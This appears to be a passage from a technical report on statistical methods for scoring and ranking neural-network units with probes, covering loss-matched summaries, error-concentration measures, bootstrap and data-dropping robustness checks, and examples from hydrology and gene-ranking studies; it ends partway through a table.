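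### Matching the summary to the training loss

The best prediction depends on the scoring method. The mean of a distribution minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show what happens when the forecast and the scoring method do not match. One forecaster knew the process generating the values and predicted the true mean each day. Another always predicted 5, and a third always predicted 0.05.

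The informed forecaster had the lowest mean squared error, 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61. But the forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The asset's values were so skewed that each day's median was less than half the mean. Predicting the median instead would have cut the informed forecaster's mean absolute error to 0.86.

The same thing can happen to a probe. Suppose a unit's activations narrow the SNR to two possibilities, 0 dB for 70% of the signals and 20 dB for the other 30%. A probe trained on squared error predicts the average, 6 dB. Its squared errors are 36 and 196 dB², with a mean of 84 and a median of 36. A probe trained on absolute error predicts 0 dB, which raises the mean squared error to 120 dB² but lowers the median to zero. The unit's median squared error is therefore 36 or 0 dB² depending on how the probe was trained, although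 the unit carries the same information in both cases.

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to judge predicted means by absolute error. The median of the errors matches the training loss even less, because a probe can minimise it by predicting half of the signals closely and ignoring the rest. The problem disappears only when the uncertainty that remains given the activations is symmetric with a single peak, because the two kinds of training then lead to the same prediction.

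Tuononen and colleagues trained and judged their probes on squared error, so their use of the mean was consistent. Medians computed from the same saved predictions would correctly describe those probes' errors, but they would be weaker evidence about the units, because other probes might achieve much lower medians. To rank the units by MAE, researchers should train new probes on absolute error, which means another 640 runs for B1-PRE.

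### Scores that pool the whole dataset

Many other unit scores are calculated from totals or statistics of the whole dataset, so they don't divide simply into a share for each input the way an MSE does.

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced one for image networks. For each convolutional channel, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. It then compares the positions above the threshold with the regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as a texture or an object. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

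IoU = pixels in both regions, summed over all images / pixels in either region, summed over all images

Suppose the two regions share 5,000 of the 10,000 pixels they cover together in one image. In each of nine other images, they cover 100 pixels together and share none. The average of the ten per-image scores is 0.05, but the pooled score is 5,000 / 10,900, or 0.46. Images with large regions dominate the pooled score even when the channel fails on most images. The relative error in the earlier table is also a ratio of two totals, but its denominator is the same for every unit, whereas the IoU's denominator changes with the channel's activations.

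According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the method labels a channel an interpretable detector when its IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that it excludes most units even in the best-scoring network.

Correlation is another common score. It measures how closely a neuron's activation follows the presence of a concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, write it as an average over inputs:

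correlation = average of (standardised activation × standardised concept label)

Standardising a value means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each input has its own term here, but the means and standard deviations come from the whole dataset, so removing one input changes the terms of all the others. The terms can also be negative, which makes their shares of the total harder to interpret than shares of a squared error.

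When a concept is rare, the correlation depends on very few inputs even if nothing is wrong. If the concept is present in one input out of 1,000 and the neuron follows it perfectly, that 0.1% of inputs supplies 99.9% of the score. A random sample of a few hundred inputs would often contain no example of the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore oversampled the inputs that seemed likely to contribute most and corrected for this with weights, which cut the labelling cost about thirtyfold.

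Labelling errors also matter more when a concept is rare. The online raters in their study were wrong about 13% of the time. If only one of 1,000 inputs contains the concept, a single rater with that error rate would wrongly report it in about 130 of the others.

### Sanity checks of neuron-explanation scores

In their earlier paper, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores, meant to measure how well a description such as "dogs" fits a neuron. They started from the best available labels for each neuron and damaged them in two ways. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until their number doubles, to imitate a description that is too general.

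A useful score should drop in both cases. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in experiments on vision and language models and in a theoretical version with ideal neurons. The table gives some of the experimental results as the percentage of neurons whose score dropped.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
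| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, half of inputs from the top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Recall here is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron strongly. Besides correlation and IoU, only cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. The F1-score always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

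Most of the failures came from rare concepts. If a neuron responds to exactly one input in 10,000 and the labels match it perfectly, accuracy is 100%. Doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy to 99.99%, too small a drop to pass the extra-labels test, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. When neurons were active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the theoretical extra-labels test.

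The last row of the table concerns the choice of inputs rather than the formula. Ordinary correlation passes comfortably on a uniform sample but fails when half of the sample consists of the neuron's strongest activations. Testing a probe mainly on unusual signals could distort the MSE in a similar way, unless the average is weighted to correct for the sampling.

Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. It fails because deleting half of the labels at random leaves the first average roughly unchanged. However, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods for ranking neurons in language models and found that this one agreed most with the others.

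The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Fan and colleagues ranked many neurons for one concept, scoring every neuron against the same labels, whereas the sanity checks compare different labels for one neuron. Agreement between methods is still weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a flaw. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

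### The case for and against robust summaries

When errors are skewed, the median, the trimmed mean and the share of wins are useful because a few extreme inputs have little effect on them. But those inputs may be the ones that matter most. A channel in B1-PRE could lose all information about the SNR on the 31% of signals that account for most of its error and keep the same median. If the receiver also made most of its bit errors on those signals, an engineer who looked only at the median would miss the weakness they most need to find.

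The work on neuron explanations partly supports this objection. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of raw values, which limits the influence of extreme activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect explanations when the correct one was known. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, ordinary correlation scored 0.88 and Spearman correlation 0.09. Most inputs neither activated the neuron nor contained the concept, and their ranks outweighed those of the few informative inputs. This result applies less directly to the receiver, because every signal has an SNR and no large group of inputs is irrelevant.

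The mean does not measure importance either. It weights signals by the square of the probe's error in decibels, and a signal can get a large weight because it is difficult, its label is wrong or the probe trained badly, none of which makes it important to the receiver's users. This weighting is a good reason not to treat the mean as neutral, but it doesn't justify discarding signals that nobody has examined. An investigator who cares more about some signals can weight them explicitly, for instance by the number of bits the receiver gets wrong, or report them as a separate group.

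For probes trained on squared error, the MSE relative to the constant baseline is a reasonable main score, reported alongside the median and the pairwise share of wins. If all three rank two units the same way, the choice of summary matters little for that pair. If they disagree, as they do for A and B, the signals with the largest errors need an explanation before anyone decides which unit is more informative. Investigators should choose the main score before seeing the results, because by choosing among nine summaries afterwards they could put either unit first.

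## Checking how concentrated the error is

When the MSE and the median rank two units differently, it is usually because a minority of inputs accounts for most of one unit's error. The top share measures this concentration as the fraction of a unit's total error that comes from a stated fraction of the inputs, those with the largest errors. Even a well-behaved probe makes many small errors and few large ones, so its top share will be higher than an even split would give. It is fairer to compare a unit's top share with the one that ordinary errors would produce.

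### Computing and plotting the top share

Sort the unit's errors from largest to smallest and call them s₁, s₂ and so on down to s_N. The share of the k largest is their running total divided by the full total:

T(k) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

For the six invented signals in the first table of errors, this gives:

| Signals counted | Fraction of signals | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Always 7.5 dB |
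|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 93% | 21% | 38% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 95% | 43% | 76% | 73% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% | 64% | 86% | 85% |
| 4 | 67% | 99% | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plot shows the fraction of inputs, k/N, on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis. If all errors were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. A logarithmic horizontal axis helps with large test sets, because a linear one squeezes the top 1% of inputs against the left edge. Plotting all of a layer's units together makes it easy to spot a unit whose curve starts much higher than the rest.

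Pernot and Savin (2020), in *Using the Gini coefficient to characterize the shape of computational chemistry error*, used a mirror image of this curve to compare methods for calculating the properties of molecules and solids. They added up the errors from smallest to largest, which gives the Lorenz curve that economists use to describe the distribution of wealth. If L(p) is the share of the total error that comes from the smallest fraction p of the errors, the top share is 1 − L(1 − p). Their reference values are for absolute errors and don't apply to an MSE, because squaring makes the errors more unequal.

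### What single numbers miss

The quickest test for one disastrous error is the largest input's share of the total squared error, s₁ divided by the total. This share is hard to interpret without the size of the test set. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest squared error supplies about 8% of the total among 100 inputs but only about 0.4% among 3,200. The test also doesn't detect a group of inputs that together supply much of the error. Ten inputs that supply 5% each make up half of the total, although none of them looks extreme on its own.

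Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing lets the few largest errors dominate, so skewness can vary a lot between test sets. Small samples also limit skewness, which can be at most (N − 2)/√(N − 1) for N values. Unit A's errors have a skewness of 1.79, almost exactly the maximum for six values. A large sample of squared Gaussian misses has a higher skewness, 2.83, although no single input there supplies anywhere near 93% of the error.

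Pernot and Savin measured skewness as the mean minus the median, divided by the average distance from the median, because moment-based formulas are not robust to outliers. Their measure always lies between −1 and 1. Unit A scores 0.94, and squared Gaussian errors score about 0.64. Neither this measure nor the moment-based one shows how much of the total error comes from the largest errors.

The Gini coefficient summarises the Lorenz curve as twice the area between it and the diagonal. It is 0 when all errors are equal and approaches 1 when a single input accounts for all the error. For absolute errors, Pernot and Savin give 0.41 for a Gaussian and 0.33 for a uniform distribution, both centred on zero. They found that values between these two are ambiguous, because a bias in the predictions can offset a long tail.

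The top share has the same weakness. Suppose a probe's predictions are on average 5 dB too high, with a Gaussian scatter of 1 dB around that average. Nearly every squared error is then close to 25 dB², and the top 31% of signals supply only about 45% of the total, an even distribution that comes from a defect in the probe. Pernot and Savin correct for this by subtracting the most common signed error before taking absolute values, which requires the saved predictions.

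None of these measures reflects the size of the errors. A unit whose squared errors are 0.01 and 1 dB² has the same top-share curve as one whose errors are 1 and 100 dB². *Impact of non-normal error distributions* (2020) warns that heavy tails carry a risk of large errors that the usual averages don't show, and uses probabilities from the distribution of absolute errors instead. For the receiver, it would be useful to report the percentage of signals on which a probe's error exceeds 10 dB alongside the curve.

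### What ordinary errors produce

Tuononen and colleagues do not compare their cumulative shares with a reference distribution. The formulas and reference values below provide one, but they were calculated for this report and are not results from the study.

**Gaussian misses.** Suppose the miss y − ŷ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation cancels out of the share, so it can be set to 1. Let φ be the standard normal density, and let z be the value that a miss exceeds in size with probability p. The average squared miss is 1, so the top fraction p supplies

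T(p) = 2 ∫ x² φ(x) dx, from z to infinity

The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so integrating by parts gives

T(p) = 2zφ(z) + 2 ∫ φ(x) dx = p + 2zφ(z)

At p = 0.31, z is 1.015 and φ(z) is 0.238, so the top share is 0.31 + 0.48, or about 79%.

**Laplace misses.** The size of a Laplace miss, measured in units of the distribution's width, has density e^(−x). It exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so the cut-off for the top fraction p is t = −ln p. The average squared miss is 2, which gives

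T(p) = ½ ∫ x² e^(−x) dx, from t to infinity = p(1 + t + t²/2)

At p = 0.31, t is 1.17 and the top share is about 89%.

**The constant baseline.** If the property is uniform over a range of width W, a predictor that always outputs the mean has misses spread evenly in size from 0 to W/2. The smallest fraction 1 − p of them lie below (1 − p)W/2. The integral of x² grows with the cube of its upper limit, so these small misses supply (1 − p)³ of the total, and

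T(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³

At p = 0.31 this is about 67%.

The next table applies the formulas to a test set of 3,226 signals, of which 1,000 signals make up 31%. It also includes a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, in which the chance of a miss larger than x falls only as fast as 1/x³ for large x.

| Measure, for squared errors | Constant baseline | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
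|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.09% | 0.4% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| Top 10 (0.31%) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 24% |
| Top 100 (3.1%) | 9% | 20% | 33% | 51% |
| Top 1,000 (31%) | 67% | 79% | 89% | 91% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Skewness | 0.64 | 2.8 | 6.6 | infinite |

The largest error varies between test sets, so the table gives its average share. For Student's t, the table gives the median share instead, because occasional enormous values make the average less representative.

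The top 31% accounts for 89% of the error when errors are Laplace and 91% when they are truly heavy-tailed, so it barely separates the two cases. The difference is clear in the top ten signals, which account for 7% and 24%. An investigator worried about a handful of extreme inputs should therefore look at the left end of the curve, where a few inputs can make a visible difference.

Simulation gives the same reference values without calculus, for a test set of any size N. The procedure is to draw N Gaussian numbers, square them, sort the squares from largest to smallest and take a running total. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much a sound probe's curve would vary by chance. For 3,226 Gaussian errors, the share of the total squared error that comes from the largest 31% has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

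### The receiver study's figures against these references

In the receiver's B1-PRE layer, the largest 1,000 errors made up over 80% of a channel's total error, and the largest single error made up about 1%. Tuononen and colleagues called this pattern long-tailed. But if the misses were Gaussian, with no outliers, the largest 1,000 errors would still make up 79% of the total. The reported "over 80%" is slightly above that, but it could mean 81% or 88%.

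The largest error is a little more informative. In 90% of Gaussian test sets of this size, it would supply between 0.34% and 0.58% of the total. For Laplace misses the range is 0.75% to 1.9%, which includes the reported 1%. The tail therefore seems heavier than Gaussian, but the reported 1% is far below the 5% typical of Student's t. The published figures show skew, as squared errors nearly always do, but not domination by a few outliers.

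Tuononen and colleagues also plotted the shares of the ten and one hundred largest errors but didn't discuss them. These shares would test their reading better than the 1,000-signal share does. For a typical channel, shares near 3% and 20% would fit Gaussian misses, while shares near 24% and 51% would support their reading.

Channel 57's errors have a maximum, mean and deviation ten times as large as channel 20's. This also looks like a difference in scale, not in the shape of the tail. Multiplying all of channel 20's squared errors by ten would produce this gap and leave the top-share curve, skewness and Gini coefficient unchanged. If channel 57's errors were instead large on only a few signals, its maximum and deviation would probably exceed channel 20's by a much larger factor than its mean does.

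As long as the predictions stay within the range of SNRs in the data, a channel with a largest share of 1% has an MSE of at most about 38 dB², well below the constant baseline. If channel 57 is typical of its layer in this respect, it still contains some information about the SNR, and removing it could lose that information. Channel 20's MSE would then be at most about 4 dB², a typical error of 2 dB.

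The full set of per-input errors, which Tuononen and colleagues did not publish, could settle several points:

- Whether the figures for a typical channel hide a few channels with far more concentrated errors.
- Whether the probes for some channels are biased, which would make their errors look more even than they are. This also requires the sign of each miss.
- Whether the slight excess over the Gaussian values comes from rare failures or from a broad class of harder signals.

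### Why an informative unit can have more concentrated errors

A unit can have a low top share and still be predicted poorly. In the six-signal example, the largest error makes up 93% of unit A's total and only 38% of unit C's, but C's probe does no better than a constant prediction. C's errors are spread out because the probe misses most signals by several decibels.

The same contrast appears in larger datasets. Suppose a unit lets its probe predict the SNR to within about 1 dB on 90% of signals, but contains no information about the SNR on the remaining 10%, where the probe falls back on the mean. The MSE is

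0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 102 = 11.1 dB²

The uninformative 10% of signals supply 10.2 of the first unit's 11.1 dB², so its largest 10% of errors make up at least 92% of the total. For a second unit that is uninformative on every signal, the largest 10% make up 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The first unit has about a ninth of the second unit's MSE, and its error is far more concentrated. Improving the second unit's predictions on most signals, while leaving a few unchanged, would raise the share from its largest 10% without increasing any error.

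Mixing easy and hard inputs produces heavy tails even when neither group is unusual. Suppose the errors are Gaussian in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 dB for the easy 80% of signals and 3 dB for the hard 20%. The 1% of signals with the largest errors then account for 19% of the total squared error, compared with 8% for a single Gaussian and 16% for a Laplace distribution. Among 3,226 signals, the largest error would account for about 1.2% of the total, and the largest 1,000 for about 89%. These shares are close to the Laplace values, even though no probe is faulty and no label is wrong.

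A general formula explains why. Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is the average fourth power of the miss divided by the square of the average squared miss. It equals 3 for any single Gaussian centred on zero. If each signal's miss is Gaussian with its own variance v, the average fourth power is three times the average of v², so

kurtosis = 3 × average of v² / (average of v)² = 3 × [1 + variance of v / (average of v)²]

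The kurtosis is above 3 whenever signals differ in difficulty, and is about 7.5 in the 80/20 example. The Laplace distribution is also a mixture of this kind, with exponentially distributed variances and a kurtosis of 6. So when a unit's errors follow the Laplace curve, the most likely explanation may be that difficulty varies gradually across signals, with no separate class of outliers.

A simple test is to divide the signals into groups that should be similar in difficulty, for instance by true SNR, and compute a top-share curve for each group after subtracting the group's average signed miss. If the curves within groups are close to the Gaussian one and only the combined curve is steeper, the concentration comes from differences between groups. If one group's curve is still much steeper than the Gaussian one, that group contains unusual inputs worth examining. Each group needs at least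 a few hundred signals, or the left end of its curve will be mostly noise.

### A documented case: errors in river-flow models

Hydrology is a clear example of a field where a few data points dominate the error. Hydrological models predict a river's daily flow from weather records, and researchers often judge them by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is R² applied to the flow.

Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, measured how much this score and another popular one, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, depend on which days are in the record. They found substantial uncertainty in both scores across a large sample of catchments (areas of land that drain into a river). They attribute this to the heavy tails of squared errors, which let a few data points heavily influence the scores. They argue that ignoring this uncertainty undermines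 the conclusions of many modelling studies, and that anyone comparing models needs to report it.

*Bootstrap Analyses of Sampling Uncertainty in Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, the manual for the analysis software (Clark and Shook, 2025), says the software uses a dataset of 671 catchments in the contiguous United States. The software's list of sites has 670 entries, and by default it requires at least ten years of usable data. The catchments are mostly small and have had little human disturbance, so dams and water extraction are unlikely to be the main cause of the large errors.

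In an earlier study of the same 671 catchments, *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA*, Newman, Clark and colleagues (2015) measured the size of the effect. They tuned a standard model of snow and soil moisture to each catchment by minimising the root-mean-squared error of daily flow, then calculated the share of total squared error that came from the 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 worst days, the same four cut-offs as in the receiver study. The following table compares their median catchment with reference values for 5,500 days of data (about 15 years), roughly the length of each calibration period.

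| Days counted | Gaussian | Laplace | Median catchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst day | 0.3% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Worst 10 | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| Worst 100 | 13% | 24% | 70% |
| Worst 1,000 | 62% | 76% | 96% |

The worst day accounted for about 30 times the share of error expected from Gaussian errors, and in 15 catchments a single day accounted for at least half of the total. In the receiver, the largest error was only about twice the Gaussian expectation. In both cases, a minority of inputs accounts for most of the error, but only the river models depend on a handful of data points.

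The locations of the worst catchments support the explanation that some inputs are easy and others hard. Newman and colleagues found that days with extreme errors were more common in arid catchments with little snow. Rivers there are nearly dry for long periods, when absolute errors tend to be small, and then flood after an occasional storm. Where more of the water comes from melting snow, flows are steadier and errors are more even. Catchments where the ten worst days accounted for more of the error also tended to score lower on data outside the calibration period.

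Clark and Shook's software measures the uncertainty of a score by recalculating it on 1,000 artificial records, each made by drawing whole years from the original river data at random with replacement. It draws years rather than single days because consecutive days have similar flows and errors. Clark and Shook explain in *Using gumboot* that the method works only if the blocks it draws, here years, are approximately independent. Some probing datasets may need the same precaution. Separately simulated radio signals may be independent enough to draw one at a time, but successive slots from one recorded transmission would not be, so an investigator would have to draw whole recordings.

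## Testing whether a few inputs decide the ranking

A few inputs can supply most of a unit's error without determining its rank. Suppose unit D has a squared error of 1 on each of 990 inputs and 400 on each of the other ten, while unit E has 2 on each of the 990 and 400 on each of the same ten. Those ten inputs supply 80% of D's total error and 67% of E's, but they add the same amount to both totals, so D ranks first with or without them. A test of the ranking therefore has to compare the units input by input.

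### Paired differences

For two units, call the one with the lower MSE the winner. The paired difference on input i is

d(i) = e(i, loser) − e(i, winner)

The mean of these differences is the gap between the two MSEs. A difference is positive when the winner has the lower squared error on that input, and zero when the two units have the same squared error.

Pairing also gives a better measure of uncertainty. The standard error of a mean indicates how much the mean would vary from sample to sample, and equals the standard deviation of the values divided by √N. D and E have MSEs of 4.99 and 5.98, each with a standard error of about 1.25, so separate error bars would make them look tied. Their paired differences are 1 on 990 inputs and 0 on the ten hard inputs, so the gap of 0.99 has a standard error of only 0.003. The errors on the hard inputs inflate both separate standard errors but cancel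 in the differences.

### The data-dropping check

If the probes stay fixed, removing an input lowers the sum of the paired differences by exactly d(i) and leaves every other difference unchanged. This makes it easy to find the smallest set of inputs whose removal reverses the order:

1. Add up the paired differences.
2. Sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Subtract them from the sum in that order until it becomes negative.

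The number of subtractions is the exact answer, because no other set of the same size could lower the sum further. The check works for any score that averages per-input errors, including the MAE, but not for medians or pooled scores such as the IoU.

Often the claim is about a set of units, such as the ten most informative channels in a layer. The set changes only if a member falls behind a non-member, so the check runs on every pair of one member and one non-member, and the smallest count from any pair is the count for the set. For ten channels out of 64, there are 10 × 54 = 540 pairs.

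Checking only the tenth and eleventh channels is not enough, because the closest pair isn't always the easiest to reverse. Suppose unit F leads unit G by 1 on each of 1,000 inputs. F also leads unit H by 3,000 on one input but trails it by 1 on the other 999. The MSE gap between F and H is about twice the gap between F and G, yet removing one input puts H ahead of F, and no removal can put G ahead. To test the order of all 64 channels, however, it is enough to check the 63 pairs of neighbours, since the order can't change unless at least one of those pairs swaps.

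### A worked example

In the ten-input example, unit A did better on nine inputs and much worse on the tenth. The same pattern can occur with 1,000 inputs, where A has a squared error of 1 on 990 inputs and 251 on the other ten, while B has a squared error of 3 on all of them. A's MSE is 3.5 and B's is 3, so B ranks higher. The paired difference, A's squared error minus B's, is −2 on the 990 inputs and 248 on the other ten.

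| Inputs removed | Sum of differences | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | B |
| 1 | 252 | B |
| 2 | 4 | B |
| 3 | −244 | A |

Removing three inputs, or 0.3% of the data, is enough to put A first.

The bootstrap, by contrast, measures how much the result would vary from one random sample to another. Clark and Shook's software applies this method to river-flow records. Here, each resample consists of 1,000 inputs drawn with replacement. Each drawn input is kept together with its errors for both units, which preserves the pairing.

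If a resample contains K hard inputs, counting repeats, the sum of its differences is 250K − 2,000. B is ahead when K is above 8, A is ahead when K is below 8, and the units tie when K is 8. K averages 10, so B leads in about 67% of resamples, A leads in 22%, and the rest are ties. The middle 95% of the resampled gaps run from −1.0 to 2.25, so these data do not establish that B is better. The 67% describes only how steady the order is when the sample changes at random, not the probability that B is better.

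### Why the two answers differ

The bootstrap resamples the inputs at random, while the data-dropping check removes the inputs that most affect the ranking. In the example, removing three inputs at random would reverse the order about once in 1.4 million attempts, because all three would have to be among the ten hard ones.

More data also affects the two methods differently. Suppose the test set grows to 100,000 inputs and 1% are still hard. The gap stays at 0.5, but its standard error falls from 0.79 to 0.08, and B leads in nearly every resample. Reversing the order now requires removing 202 inputs, which is still only 0.2% of the data.

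Unit B is better only if more than 0.8% of inputs are hard. With 100,000 inputs, an investigator can be confident that the share in this population is close to 1%. But if the investigator applies the ranking to signals from another source, where 0.7% are hard, A is better. The bootstrap is the right way to test whether another sample from the same source would give the same order. The data-dropping check shows how small a change in the mix of inputs could reverse that order.

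| Comparison | Inputs | Winner leads in | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 | 67% of resamples | 3 (0.3%) |
| A and B, larger test set | 100,000 | virtually all | 202 (0.2%) |
| D and E | 1,000 | virtually all | cannot be reversed |
| Two units that differ by 1 on every input, 12 in favour of one and 8 of the other | 20 | 76% of resamples | 5 (25%) |

In the last comparison, no small group of inputs decides the order, but the sample is too small to settle it, so more data would help. For A and B on the larger test set, more data from the same source would not make the ranking depend less on the hard inputs.

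### Leave-one-out and gene rankings

Leave-one-out is the simplest version of data dropping. It recomputes the ranking once for each input, with only that input removed. This finds single influential inputs but can miss small influential groups. In the example, B stays first whichever single input is removed, but removing three inputs together can reverse the order.

In *Detect Influential Points of Feature Rankings*, Wang and Lu (2023) applied leave-one-out to ten cancer datasets of 96 to 339 tissue samples each. They ranked more than 13,000 genes by how clearly their activity differed between tumours and normal tissue, and kept the top 200. They then left out each sample in turn and added up the resulting changes in rank, giving more weight to genes near the top.

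In six of the datasets, one sample stood clearly apart from the rest. A seventh had two candidates, and three had none. In a follow-up analysis of the lung squamous cell dataset, removing one of the 147 samples substantially changed the top ten pathways (groups of genes that work together). In the stomach dataset, removing the most influential sample left only one of the original top ten pathways in the top ten.

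But in the liver dataset only two survived, and no sample had stood apart. So a large change in a later result can mean that the later analysis is unstable, even if the removed sample is ordinary. Wang and Lu judged the gaps by eye and describe their method as giving indications to investigate before drawing a conclusion.

Which input is most influential also depends on how the rank changes are weighted. In the breast cancer dataset, three ways of weighting them gave three different most influential samples. One mainly reflected changes between places 150 and 200, another between 100 and 150, and the third between 50 and 100. An investigator who cares only about the top ten channels should measure changes in the top ten.

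Researchers sometimes average a ranking over many random subsets of the data to make it more stable. Wang and Lu point out that this does little to reduce the influence of extreme samples. If each subset contains 90% of the data, each extreme sample is in 90% of the subsets. Much smaller subsets leave extreme samples out more often, but they make the ranking less stable for other reasons.

Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, found similar sensitivity in a larger dataset used to compare gene activity in intestinal cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. Removing one cell out of more than 1,000 could change two or three of the top ten gene sets. Removing less than 2% of the cells could change at least half of them.

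### Intervals for ranks

A ranking of many units needs an interval for each unit's place. One option is to rank all the units in every bootstrap resample and report the middle 95% of each unit's places. Another comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's place on the site is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals can share a place.

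For probe errors, it is better to use intervals for the paired differences. D and E would share first place if their separate intervals decided the matter, although D is clearly ahead. Call one channel reliably better than another if the 95% interval for their paired difference excludes zero. In a layer of 64 channels, a channel's place then lies between

1 + number of reliably better channels

and

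64 − number of reliably worse channels

Sixty-four channels form 2,016 pairs. If all the channels were equally informative, about 100 pairs would still appear different under ordinary 95% intervals. To correct for this, the investigator widens the intervals. In each resample, the investigator subtracts the observed gap from the resampled gap for every pair, divides by the pair's standard error, and records the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96.

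### When the bootstrap becomes unreliable

The bootstrap can only reuse errors already in the sample. It is therefore unreliable when the average depends on errors so rare that the sample contains few or none.

If a probe's errors follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the squared errors have a finite mean but an infinite variance. The average of any sample then depends heavily on its few largest errors. About 37% of resamples leave out the largest error, and no resample can contain a larger one, so bootstrap intervals for the mean are unreliable no matter how large the sample is.

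This problem doesn't arise for the receiver's squared errors as long as the cap of 1,225 dB² holds, but the bootstrap can also fail with capped errors. Suppose A's hard inputs are rarer and worse, with one in 1,000 having an error of 2,501. The true MSEs are still 3.5 for A and 3 for B. About 37% of samples of 1,000 inputs contain no hard input, and in those samples A has the lower error on every input. A wrongly ranks first in every resample of such a sample, and the interval for the gap has zero width.

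The data-dropping check would also miss the problem, because it can only remove inputs that are in the dataset. When rare failures are plausible, the investigator needs more inputs of the kind on which they might occur.

### When the probe has to be retrained

The calculations so far keep the probes fixed and change only which inputs count towards the average. This suits doubts about the test set, such as whether it contains too many signals of one type. If some inputs are faulty, however, they may also have distorted the training. In tenfold cross-validation, each input helps to train nine of a unit's ten probes, so removing it can change the errors on other inputs.

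There is no exact shortcut for this case. Testing every set of four inputs out of 400 would require more than a billion analyses, which would take over 33 years at one second each. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) describes a fast approximation. Every data point starts with a weight of 1, and its influence score is the rate at which the result changes as that weight changes. The predicted effect of removing a set of points is minus the sum of their scores, so sorting the scores identifies the set predicted to be most damaging. For a regression line through the origin, a point's influence score is proportional to its residual times its x-value, so only points with large values of both have much influence.

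They then remove the chosen points and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion changes, it certainly depends on those points. If it doesn't, removing a different set of the same size might still change it.

Broderick and colleagues tried the method on a study of how access to small loans affected business profits in about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed it to +0.4, and removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain. The original estimate was too uncertain to establish the sign of the effect, so the first change is not very surprising. The second is more serious, because it turns an inconclusive result into an apparently firm one. Some other results they examined survived removing 5% or even 10% of the data.

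One reason the approximation can fail is masking, when several points have a large joint effect but none looks influential alone. Earlier work found failures with adversarial data and when more than 1% of the points were removed. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) studies failures in natural data when a small fraction is removed. Masking can't occur with fixed probes, because the effects of removing inputs add up.

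The method also assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient of a smooth loss is zero, which isn't true of neural probes that stop training early, like those in the receiver study. The practical alternative is to find a suspect set of inputs with the fixed-probe check, remove it from the whole dataset and retrain. Comparing two channels with ten folds takes 20 training runs for each of several seeds.

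### Retraining on resampled data

Retraining can also be part of the bootstrap. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* to test an earlier claim that a small set of neurons indicates when a language model is giving a false answer. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 348,160 neurons of the relevant kind.

The model answered each question ten times. Cavus and colleagues kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and trained one probe on all the neurons to tell the two groups apart. A penalty applied during training set nearly all the probe's weights to zero, and they selected the neurons with non-zero weights. They repeated the selection on five bootstrap resamples and measured the overlap between each pair of selections with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number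 in either.

| Questions | Neurons originally selected | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 0.47 |
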